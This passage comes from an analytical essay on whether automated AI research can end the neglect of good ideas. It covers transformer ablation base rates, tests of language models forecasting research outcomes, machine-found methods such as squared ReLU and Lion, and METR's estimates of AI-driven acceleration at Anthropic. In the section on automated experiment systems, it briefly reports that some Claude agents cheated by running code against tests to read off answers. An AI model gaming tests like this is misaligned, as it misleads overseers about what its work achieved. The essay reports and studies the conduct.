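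Six of the 19 changes scored better than the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations, six scored worse by the same margin, and seven made no clear difference. With so many comparisons, a few will look good by chance, and only two improvements remained after correcting for this. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the average score by 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps, raised it by 0.7, but at 3 billion parameters its training broke down in all three attempts. That leaves Softpick as the only clear success among the 19 changes.

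Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty when they compared three Softpick runs with the three ordinary ones, and found a 0.5 per cent probability of such a difference by chance. Correcting for 19 comparisons raises this to about 10 per cent, so Softpick too would miss the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

Other features of the study make the ideas look worse than they are. Every network used the same training settings, apart from a few that the inventors had specified, and nobody tuned them for each change. The standard transformer had already benefited from years of tuning by other people, much as Lakatos would have expected of a programme with more supporters. The networks also read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the study could not show whether a change helped with longer texts. Handling longer texts is one argument for sigmoid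 attention, which replaces the usual way of weighting tokens.

Sigmoid attention also shows how much the result depends on the measure. Its loss was only 2.4 per cent higher than the unmodified model's, but its test score was 16 points lower. A laboratory that used loss to judge ideas early would have concluded that sigmoid attention nearly matched the unmodified model.

These rates are for published ideas, most of which had already looked good in their inventors' experiments. The rate among untested ideas is probably lower, though an idea in a new area may have more room to help than a change to a mature design. Researchers in 2026 had reason to doubt any proposed improvement to the transformer, including Softpick.

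### Predicting results from descriptions

Base rates don't show whether a good judge could pick out the few valuable ideas before any experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test of this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question gives a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, and the task is to predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. In every test pair, at least one method appeared after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of their base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

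They trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of the earlier pairs and let it search for papers from before the same date. It chose correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent before this training. Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 pairs in their own areas. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). Combining the answers of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave 27 correct.

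The experts did no better than chance, but the test had only 45 pairs, and the system beat the best researchers by only two answers. Nine minutes with a summary is also less time than a researcher would spend before starting a project that takes months.

Given their scoring rule, Wen and colleagues are too harsh in saying that ordinary language models did no better than guessing. They asked the models each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25 per cent on average (½ × ½). If a model gave the same answer in both orders for 70 per cent of pairs and scored 52 per cent overall, it would be right on about three-quarters of the pairs it answered consistently. The human experts answered each question only once, so 50 per cent was the right baseline for them.

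The most realistic trial used 33 unpublished ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Other researchers had implemented them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 (63.6 per cent). Coin tosses would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. Always choosing the baseline would also have scored well if most of the ideas had failed, and Wen and colleagues do not report how often that choice would have been right.

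A smaller model can learn the same task. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion weights. It scored 77.1 per cent under the same two-order rule, compared with 61.1 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The smaller model was right on 71 per cent of pairs with a modest performance gap and 86 per cent when the gap was twice as large, which is encouraging because big improvements matter most.

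However, their main test split the ideas within each period at random, so the model had trained on other ideas from the same years. On 705 pairs from other fields, based on papers from 2024 or later, the trained versions that did best on the main test scored 46 to 49 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 46. The newer pairs differed in subject and date, and many had smaller gaps, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. On 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67.5 per cent, well above guessing but below the 77 per cent scored by the system trained on such pairs.

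This level of skill would still be useful to a laboratory with more ideas than it can test. Suppose a forecaster passes 77 per cent of valuable ideas and rejects 77 per cent of worthless ones. This is only an illustration, since comparing two ideas is a different task from judging one. Of the 1,000 ideas in the earlier example, the forecaster would pass about 235, including roughly 8 of the 10 valuable ones. The laboratory would avoid about three-quarters of the experiments, although only about 3 per cent of the ideas it tested would be valuable.

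These experiments also measure how well a model predicts near-term results, not whether it can recognise ideas that will succeed much later. A forecaster in 1997 would have been right to predict that statistical translation would beat neural translation. Developers who reward a model for predicting the next benchmark result therefore train it to prefer mature ideas over promising ones that still lack a complement. To test for long-term foresight, researchers would have to ask which of two losing ideas will win in ten years, then wait that long to score the answers.

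### Citations as a measure of research taste

Citations seem to give a longer-term measure of a paper's value. One early benchmark for research taste uses 38 papers selected from the first three months of 2024, all on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranks them by how fast they accumulated citations over the first 15 months. Several leading models of late 2025 compared descriptions of the papers in pairs, and the resulting rankings were checked against the citation ranking. All the models did about equally badly. Even with the full introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results, one of the best reached a correlation of only 0.525.

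The failure may be due to the measure as much as to the models. A paper can gather citations because its authors are famous, it names a popular problem, or it supplies a convenient baseline for others to beat. The benchmark also included only papers with at least 20 citations, which makes it unsuitable for studying recognition lag because it excludes the ignored ones. Citations measure what the field has noticed, so a ranking by citations in 1975 would have put Linnainmaa's thesis near the bottom, and a model that reproduced that ranking would have repeated the field's mistake.

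### Choosing the next step in a project

Much of research taste consists of smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on its researchers' working sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

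The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Since Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, these figures do not mean that the model has better judgement overall. The company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. At these two rates, the newer model would beat researchers more often than not only if detours made up more than about two-thirds of all decisions:

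0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5, so p > 0.68

Another problem is that the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but not where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had carried it out. A plausible untried plan will usually look better than one known to have wasted time. This favours every model, so it cannot easily explain the rise from 51 to 64 per cent, which is the more informative result. Anthropic could remove the advantage by carrying out both suggestions on a sample of the problems and comparing the results.

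Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite this test and the one by Wen and colleagues as evidence that AI systems sometimes judge research better than experts. But both tests concern results that arrive within hours or months, and neither measures whether a model can recognise an idea that will look bad for ten years.

### Keeping the answer out of the question

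Tests of a language model's foresight are easy to spoil, because most models are trained on text that describes what happened later. If we ask a current model whether convolutional networks looked promising in 1989, its training data already includes their later success. Telling it to ignore everything after 1989 does not help much, since we cannot check whether it has.

A small leak can raise a score considerably. If a model has seen the outcomes of a share q of the questions and answers the others correctly with probability a, its score is

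q + (1 − q)·a

A model that correctly predicts 60 per cent of the outcomes it hasn't seen will score 68 per cent on a test if it has already seen a fifth of the answers. If it has seen half of them, it will score 80 per cent and appear much better at judging ideas than it is.

A model can get the answer from sources other than its training text. A search tool may return a later paper that mentions the result, which is why Wen and colleagues limited searches by date. Somebody who summarises an old idea today may emphasise the part that later proved important. Mule and colleagues had people check the descriptions in their test set partly to remove leftover statements about results. Dates can also mislead, because researchers often post a paper online months before a conference publishes it. Later information is even harder to catch in reprints. For example, a filter that used the AlexNet paper's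 original date of 2012 would let in the retrospective opening of its later reprint.

If a test includes only famous ideas, a model that has read nothing can get full marks by calling every idea promising. The score therefore has to count how many forgotten ideas from the same year the model wrongly recommends.

The most direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery. For diffusion models, the training text could stop at the end of 2014. We would then give the model every method that machine learning conferences published in 2015, let it choose 5 per cent for further work, and see whether the diffusion paper was among them. A random choice would include it one time in twenty, so a single success would prove little, and the test would need dozens of ideas from different years.

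Such a model would probably be weaker than today's because it would have less text to learn from, so its failures would be hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021. The same training that raised GPT-4.1 to 77 per cent raised GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent. They suspect that GPT-3.5 both reasoned less well and knew too little recent research, but their experiment cannot separate the two causes. The problem would be worse for backpropagation in the 1970s, because far less digital text survives from before then.

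Researchers could partly correct for this by giving the dated model easier questions from its own period, such as which of two methods from 1972 gave the smaller error. If it did well on those but still ranked Werbos's proposal low, that would be evidence that the value of backpropagation was hard to see at the time. If it ranked the proposal near the top, it would be harder to excuse the years of neglect on those grounds.

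## Checking what automated experiments have found and what held up

Researchers have used programs to search for better machine learning methods for more than ten years, and some of the findings are old enough for us to see what became of them. For each one we should ask whether it was new, whether the gain survived in larger models against a well-tuned rival, whether people outside the original team adopted it, and how long that took. A finding that wasn't new can still be useful, because if a search turns up a published idea that the field had neglected, that is direct evidence that automated experiments can end neglect.

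### Ten thousand recurrent networks

By 2014 the LSTM had a simpler rival, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), and nobody knew whether either design was close to the best possible. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, used a program to search for a better one. It kept a list of the 100 best designs so far, beginning with the LSTM and the GRU, and made random changes to them, such as swapping activation functions or replacing an addition with a multiplication. Each new design first had to read five symbols and repeat them in order. About 1,000 of the 10,000 designs it tried passed, and the program trained each of those with 220 different settings on average.

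The three best designs all looked much like the GRU, and none beat both the LSTM and the GRU in every experiment. The paper's main practical advice was fifteen years old. An LSTM updates its memory c at each step by

cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + (new information)

where f, the forget gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a constant b, the gate's bias. With small random weights and b = 0, f starts near 0.5. After ten steps only a thousandth of the stored value remains, and the error signal passing back along the memory shrinks just as fast. With b = 1, f starts at about 0.73 and 4 per cent survives ten steps. With b = 2, 28 per cent does. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins had recommended a positive bias in 2000, in the paper that introduced the forget gate, but Jozefowicz and his co-authors found that many practitioners had never heard of it.

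| Design | Sums with up to 8 digits (% of characters right) | Artificial XML (% of characters right) | English text (perplexity, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| LSTM with b = 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |
| Search's best design for sums and XML | 92.1 | 47.5 | 94.6 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues write that the forget-gate bias closes the gap between the LSTM and the better designs, which slightly overstates its effect. The bias removed all of the GRU's lead over the LSTM on sums and just over half of it on XML, but only about a third of the new design's lead on sums and two-fifths on XML. On English text, where the networks used dropout, the LSTM was ahead even without the bias.

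The search did not discover the bias, because none of its random changes could set a gate's starting bias. The researchers knew the old advice and tested it alongside the search's best designs. Those new designs never caught on, but they showed by comparison that the ordinary LSTM was weak. The fix takes one line of code and needed nothing else, so this is one of the field's clearest cases of neglect. The neglect ended quickly, because Google's TensorFlow, released later in 2015, and the Keras library both set the bias to 1 by default, so people benefited without having to know about it.

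### Activation functions found by search

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google started a much larger wave of architecture searches in 2016. They trained one neural network to design others, which meant training 12,800 image classifiers on 800 GPUs. The best design roughly matched the strongest ones made by hand. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) points out that people had restricted many such searches to building blocks so good that designs picked at random also worked well. A lot of the credit therefore belongs to whoever chose the blocks.

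In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for activation functions and settled on x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They named it Swish, though other researchers had proposed the same function in the previous year or so. It improved image classifiers by less than one percentage point, and ReLU remained the usual choice. Swish became common in language models only as part of SwiGLU, a layer that uses gating, which means multiplying one set of outputs by another. Noam Shazeer described SwiGLU in 2020, and Meta used it in its first Llama models in 2023. Swish took about six years to come into general use, and in language models it seems to have needed gating as well.

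The Primer search had far more freedom, because it assembled language models from elementary operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. So and his colleagues found that 78 per cent of random programs as long as a transformer broke down within five minutes of training, so they started the search from copies of the transformer and let it alter them. Each candidate was allotted 24 hours on one Google TPU chip, but the search stopped poor candidates early, which cut the average to about 1.1 hours. The 25,000 candidates therefore took roughly 27,500 chip-hours instead of 600,000.

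The winning program differed from the transformer in many ways, and the team spent much of the paper testing which changes mattered. Multiplying some values by −1.12 had no effect, and sharing weights between two parts of the attention mechanism usually hurt performance. A wider middle layer helped a great deal in models with 35 million weights but less in bigger ones. The two changes that helped almost everywhere were adding a short convolution inside attention and squaring the output of ReLU, so that a positive input x gives x² instead of x.

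| Model size (weights) | Compared with | Compute saved by Primer |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Original transformer | 1.7 times or more |
| 110 million | Original transformer | At least 1.8 times |
| 537 million | Google's T5 design | 4.2 times |
| 537 million | T5 design with SwiGLU and other updates | 2 times |
| 1.9 billion | Transformer similar to a small GPT-3 | 3 times |

The baseline and the length of training both change from row to row, so these figures alone don't establish that the improvement depends on scale, although So and colleagues say that the gains grow with compute. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the loss curves of Primer and the transformer were roughly parallel, which means a constant compute-equivalent gain. The larger savings come from training a model of fixed size for so long that the old design hardly improves any more. So and colleagues acknowledge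 that this could inflate the result, and say they copied T5's published training schedule to avoid doing so. The choice of baseline matters just as much. The updated T5 design matched the original's final quality in 4,600 chip-hours and Primer did so in 3,800, a saving of only 1.2 times. The factor of 2 appears at a better quality level.

The squared ReLU was not entirely new either. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had studied powers of ReLU in 2016, but few people used them, and nobody seems to have shown that they help transformers. Testing the squared version in a small transformer would have taken about a day on one chip at any time after 2017, so neither a lack of compute nor a missing complement explains the four-year delay. There are thousands of one-line changes to try, and people don't have the patience to try them all. I think this is the best example so far of an automated search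 recovering a neglected idea, although the search found it by brute force, without any judgement that the idea deserved another look.

Recognition still came slowly. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) compared the squared and ordinary versions in models of 1.3 billion weights, and the squared one averaged 50.5 per cent over eight tests, against 48.9 for the ordinary one. *Q-Sparse* (2024) adopted it because it produces more values that are exactly zero, which hardware can skip. Nvidia used it in its Nemotron-4 models in 2024, about two and a half years after the search, and *Training nGPT* (2026) reports that the newer Nemotron-3 architecture has it too. But Llama and DeepSeek's models use SwiGLU, so after five years the squared ReLU is still a minority choice. It may also have a drawback that the search did not measure. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found that squaring amplifies occasional very large values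 inside the network, which are hard to handle in the low-precision arithmetic of big training runs. Capping the values prevents this, but a tight cap worked less well than a loose one.

### Two optimisers, one found by machine

Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used a similar search to rewrite the training rule itself. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how they started from the program for AdamW, let evolution alter it, and simplified what came out into an optimiser named Lion. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and combines it with the latest gradient g:

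u = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

w ← w − η·(u + λ·w)

The sign function gives +1 or −1, so apart from the small shrinkage λ·w, every weight moves by the same distance η. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

The paper reports compute savings of up to 5 times in pretraining on one image collection, 2.3 times on diffusion models and up to 2 times on language models. It also reports that Lion needs a smaller step size than AdamW, that its advantage shrinks with small batches, and that the difference was not statistically significant on some large collections of text and of captioned images. Google soon used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Theorists also took it up, and *Lions and Muons* (2025) lists several variants and a mathematical account of what the rule optimises, which was worked out after the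 search had found the rule. The developers of large language models mostly stayed with AdamW.

Muon is a useful comparison with Lion because people designed it, in 2024, and its advertised saving on language models was also about a factor of 2. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese developers of GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all adopted it for pretraining, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. Muon reached very large models within about a year, while Lion had not done so after more than three. Yet *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon's real lead over a well-tuned AdamW is well below a factor of 2. It seems to have mattered little whether a person or a program had the idea. Developers wanted to see an optimiser work in a huge run, and someone had shown them this for Muon.

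Muon also builds on an older optimiser, Shampoo, which its designers set out to improve. Shampoo was published in 2018 and relatively neglected for six years, then regained attention after winning a section of the AlgoPerf competition in 2024. That fair public contest did more to end the neglect than any automated search had.

### Systems that write their own experiments

The earlier programs made blind changes and kept the ones that scored well. Since 2025, language models have proposed the changes, which lets the search draw on what the models learned in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, needs a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models suggest edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps a varied selection of good ones for further editing. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is much simpler. An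 AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the loss falls.

Chenglei Si, Zitong Yang and colleagues built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs many of them in parallel (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026). At Anthropic, Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers, from 0 if it does no better than the weaker model to 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

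| System | Task | Budget | Gain in the search | Test at larger scale or in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Speed up a matrix-multiplication routine for training Gemini | Not published | Routine 23% faster | Cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| autoresearch | Lower the loss of a small language model | About 700 edits in two days | About 20 useful edits | Cut the time to train a larger, GPT-2-level model by 11% |
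| Si and colleagues, pretraining | Reach a fixed loss sooner | Ten rounds of search | From 35.9 to 19.7 minutes | None at production scale |
| Si and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Raise accuracy on mathematics | Ten rounds of search | From 48.0% to 69.4% | None at production scale |
| Anthropic's agents | Weak-to-strong supervision | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Gap recovered rose from 0.23 (people, one week) to 0.97 | No significant gain with Claude Sonnet 4 |

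AlphaEvolve's result is the only one in the table that we know reached the training of a frontier model. It passed the test of scale easily because the system measured its score on the same routine that Google wanted to speed up. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so the overall saving of 1 per cent implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. Google also uses an AlphaEvolve rule to schedule jobs in its data centres, and says that it recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Neither improvement involved an idea that the field had overlooked, and engineers could have found both with enough weeks to spare, which suggests that they were missing because of a shortage of labour.

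AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result shows why the novelty check needs care. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. But a method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also takes 48. Winograd's method works only if a·b equals b·a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so nobody can apply it repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method was new because it takes 48 multiplications without that restriction.

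All of the roughly 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one, a modest test of scale, and their gains added up. They included a missing multiplier in the attention layers, better AdamW settings and a better weight decay schedule. Karpathy had been tuning this code by hand for a long time and was surprised that so much was left to improve, though he did not regard the edits as groundbreaking research. The code already used Muon and the squared ReLU, so the agent was refining a design that an earlier machine search had helped shape.

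Si and his colleagues' system got the pretraining time down to 19.7 minutes, but competitors in a public contest based on the same task had already brought it below three minutes, using Muon and the squared ReLU among other things. The system had therefore failed to put together techniques that were already public. In the reinforcement learning task, it did much better than its starting point, the group-comparison method from DeepSeek's R1. The team also trained the idea-writing model on the results of its own experiments. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model began repeating a few simple and safe suggestions. This is a bad sign for finding neglected ideas, since they are rarely safe.

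Anthropic's agents produced the largest gain, but it held up least well in later tests. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it made no significant difference when the team tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 on the company's production systems. The small models used in the search had been an unreliable proxy for Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also cheated, for instance by running code against the tests to read off the right answers, and people had to catch this. The agents did better when each started from a different vague suggestion, since otherwise they drifted towards the same ideas.

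Chan and colleagues mention another milestone, an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Two committees often disagree about the same paper, so one acceptance is weak evidence that the finding was valuable.

### How much of the research AI now does

Public experiments probably lag behind what happens inside the companies. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code was over 80 per cent by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These figures measure how much work AI does, and a laboratory could reach 100 per cent on both without finding anything its staff would not have found.

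METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to measure the effect on progress. For eleven weeks up to the end of October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

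METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which, taken literally, means that AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. The evidence for a steady acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the evidence from public models alone would also fit a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic had been more cautious. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

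A doubling without a matching rise in training compute suggests that researchers' time had been scarce. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but that compute could still run short later and many algorithms may work only at new scales.

We cannot see what the automated experiments found, which is a problem for studying neglected ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It is sensible for a company to protect such information, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether an improvement was new, how well it worked at larger scale, or whether it had already appeared in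 an old paper. If a laboratory recognises a neglected idea and keeps it secret, the rest of the field may go on neglecting it for years.

METR's other work in November suggests that models are better at doing experiments than at choosing them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script using one of two models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But the same study also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's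 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Tuning a design and recognising an idea

Almost everything that automated research has publicly achieved is tuning. A person sets the task and the score, the system starts from a working design, and each useful change improves the score soon after the system makes it. But recognising a neglected idea often means keeping a change that has no effect, or makes results worse, until it is combined with another change or used in a larger model.

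Autoresearch undoes every edit that fails to lower the loss. This rule would have rejected both of the changes that made diffusion models work, because each one either hurt results or had no effect on its own. Testing changes in pairs instead of one at a time would help and would not need much compute, since a weekend of 700 runs is enough to cover every pair among 37 changes. AlphaEvolve partly addresses the same problem by keeping a varied database, where a version with a middling score can stay long enough to be improved by a later edit.

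*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful measurement of how well models choose experiments. To separate this skill from coding, it has the tested model only describe experiments and interpret the results, while another AI system, the same in every run, writes the code. Each of the eight research problems allows 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four experienced researchers worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt on each problem set the standard. A model that needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score the best expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

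The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So models are getting faster at matching a good researcher's results, but are going beyond those results much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems themselves and deliberately chose ones with quick, clear feedback. TasteVal therefore measures skilled tuning, in which the experts no longer lead, and provides little evidence about ideas whose feedback takes years.

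A direct test of recognition would start with a large pool of ideas that researchers published at least five years ago and that no widely used model includes. An automated system would get a fixed budget to test these ideas in small experiments, alone or in combination, and then nominate twenty. Independent researchers would test those twenty and another twenty drawn at random from the same pool in much larger models against a well-tuned baseline, without knowing which were which. Most tests on famous discoveries are unreliable because the system may have already read which ideas succeeded. It could not have done so here because these ideas are still obscure.

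Zhao and colleagues' trial of changes to the transformer suggests that about one change in twenty works. At that rate, a system that chose at random would get four or more successes out of twenty less than 2 per cent of the time, so four would be good evidence of skill. Such a test is feasible. Training a model of 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Three runs for each of forty ideas would take 2 × 10²² operations, or about a week on a hundred H100s, and trying ten settings for every idea would take ten weeks. The test would miss ideas that work only in much larger models.

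Nobody seems to have run a forward-looking test of research judgement that scores answers by how the research turns out. Jaffe and Sherburn survey the existing tests, most of which look backwards, asking models to rank finished papers or checking whether the models' ideas resemble later successes. One looks forwards but scores answers by experts' preferences, so a system that shared the experts' prejudices would do well on it.

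## Estimating how much automated research would shorten the delays

Automated systems already tune designs quickly, but most of a long delay may have causes that faster tuning doesn't affect. To estimate the time saved, we have to estimate a separate speed-up for each cause and add up the delay that remains.

### Adding up the waits

We can split a recognition lag into four waits: for affordable compute, for complements, for somebody to pay attention to the idea, and for the tests that establish its value. If each wait lasts W years and automation shortens it by a factor s, the new lag is

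W₁/s₁ + W₂/s₂ + W₃/s₃ + W₄/s₄

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Wait | Years without automation | Speed-up | Years with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Complements | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Attention | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Testing | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.8 |

Automation cuts the lag by about half, even though three of the four speed-ups are large. If the compute had been available from the start, the lag for the same idea would have been six years, and automation would cut it to 0.8 years. But finding the complements might itself require large training runs. If automation then made that search only 1.5 times faster, the six-year lag would fall to 2.2 years.

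In the ten-year case, unlimited speed in everything except compute would still leave a delay of four years. Speeding up attention to ideas by a factor of 2,000 rather than 20 would save only another five weeks.

Some of the speed-ups may be too high. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and if everything except compute goes only twice as fast, a ten-year delay shrinks to seven years. Testing also takes a minimum amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs can take three months or more, whereas the table allows five weeks for all the tests together.

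Adding the waits assumes that each begins when the previous one ends. In practice, chips get cheaper while researchers are still looking for complements. If the four-year wait for compute overlaps completely with the other six years, the lag is six years without automation and four with it. Automation then saves two years instead of 5.2, because the wait for compute becomes the limit once the other work takes less than four years.

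### The wait for compute

If an experiment needs M times as much compute as a laboratory has, and the laboratory's compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is ln M / ln g years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A laboratory whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year can run an experiment that needs ten times its present compute in about 2.5 years.

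| Yearly growth in affordable compute | Wait if 10 times short | Wait if 100 times short |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (capacity added worldwide, 2023) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold (capacity added worldwide, since 2024) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.3-fold (constant budget, cheaper chips) | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

The last row uses the past growth rate of computing per dollar. To keep up with 2.5-fold growth, a laboratory has to nearly double its spending every year. A few companies can do this for a while, but a university cannot.

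Better methods also make experiments cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Karpathy's nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, faster code 2.5 and better training text 8. On this evidence, somebody with a constant budget might wait 2.5 years for a tenfold fall in cost, instead of nearly nine with cheaper hardware alone. However, people developed most of these improvements for transformers, and a neglected kind of network may not benefit from them all.

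Automated research could also lengthen the wait, because the AI systems doing the research need chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a laboratory moves half its chips from experiments to running AI researchers, and compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, the move sets its experiments back nine months.

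### The cost of retesting old ideas

Suppose a laboratory collects 10,000 ideas that researchers have set aside and tests each with 10¹⁹ operations, which takes one H100 about seven hours. The collection is not especially large, since NeurIPS received nearly as many submissions in 2021 alone.

The prices below assume that 3 × 10²³ operations cost $200,000, a mid-2025 figure from a commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

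| Test | Runs | Operations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each idea alone | 10,000 | 10²³ | $67,000 |
| Every pair | 50 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | $330 million |
| Every triple | 170 billion | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | $1.1 trillion |

Testing the ideas one at a time takes little compute, even with thirty runs for each idea (ten settings with three random starts each). Testing every pair once takes about as much compute as training Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would take three weeks to test every pair and about 190 years to test every triple.

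Automated systems could write the code to test old ideas quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. People took an average of 103 hours to implement each of the unpublished ideas that Wen, Si and colleagues used to test their forecasting system. At the same number of tokens per hour, implementing 10,000 such ideas would take about 6 × 10¹⁰ tokens, which OpenAI could generate in about ten minutes. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. Even so, a shortage of people to try old ideas would no longer explain much of a delay.

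Tests on this scale also produce many false successes. If one useless pair in a thousand looks good by chance, 50,000 will pass. Repeating the runs that passed removes nearly all the false successes, but also some real improvements too small to show up reliably.

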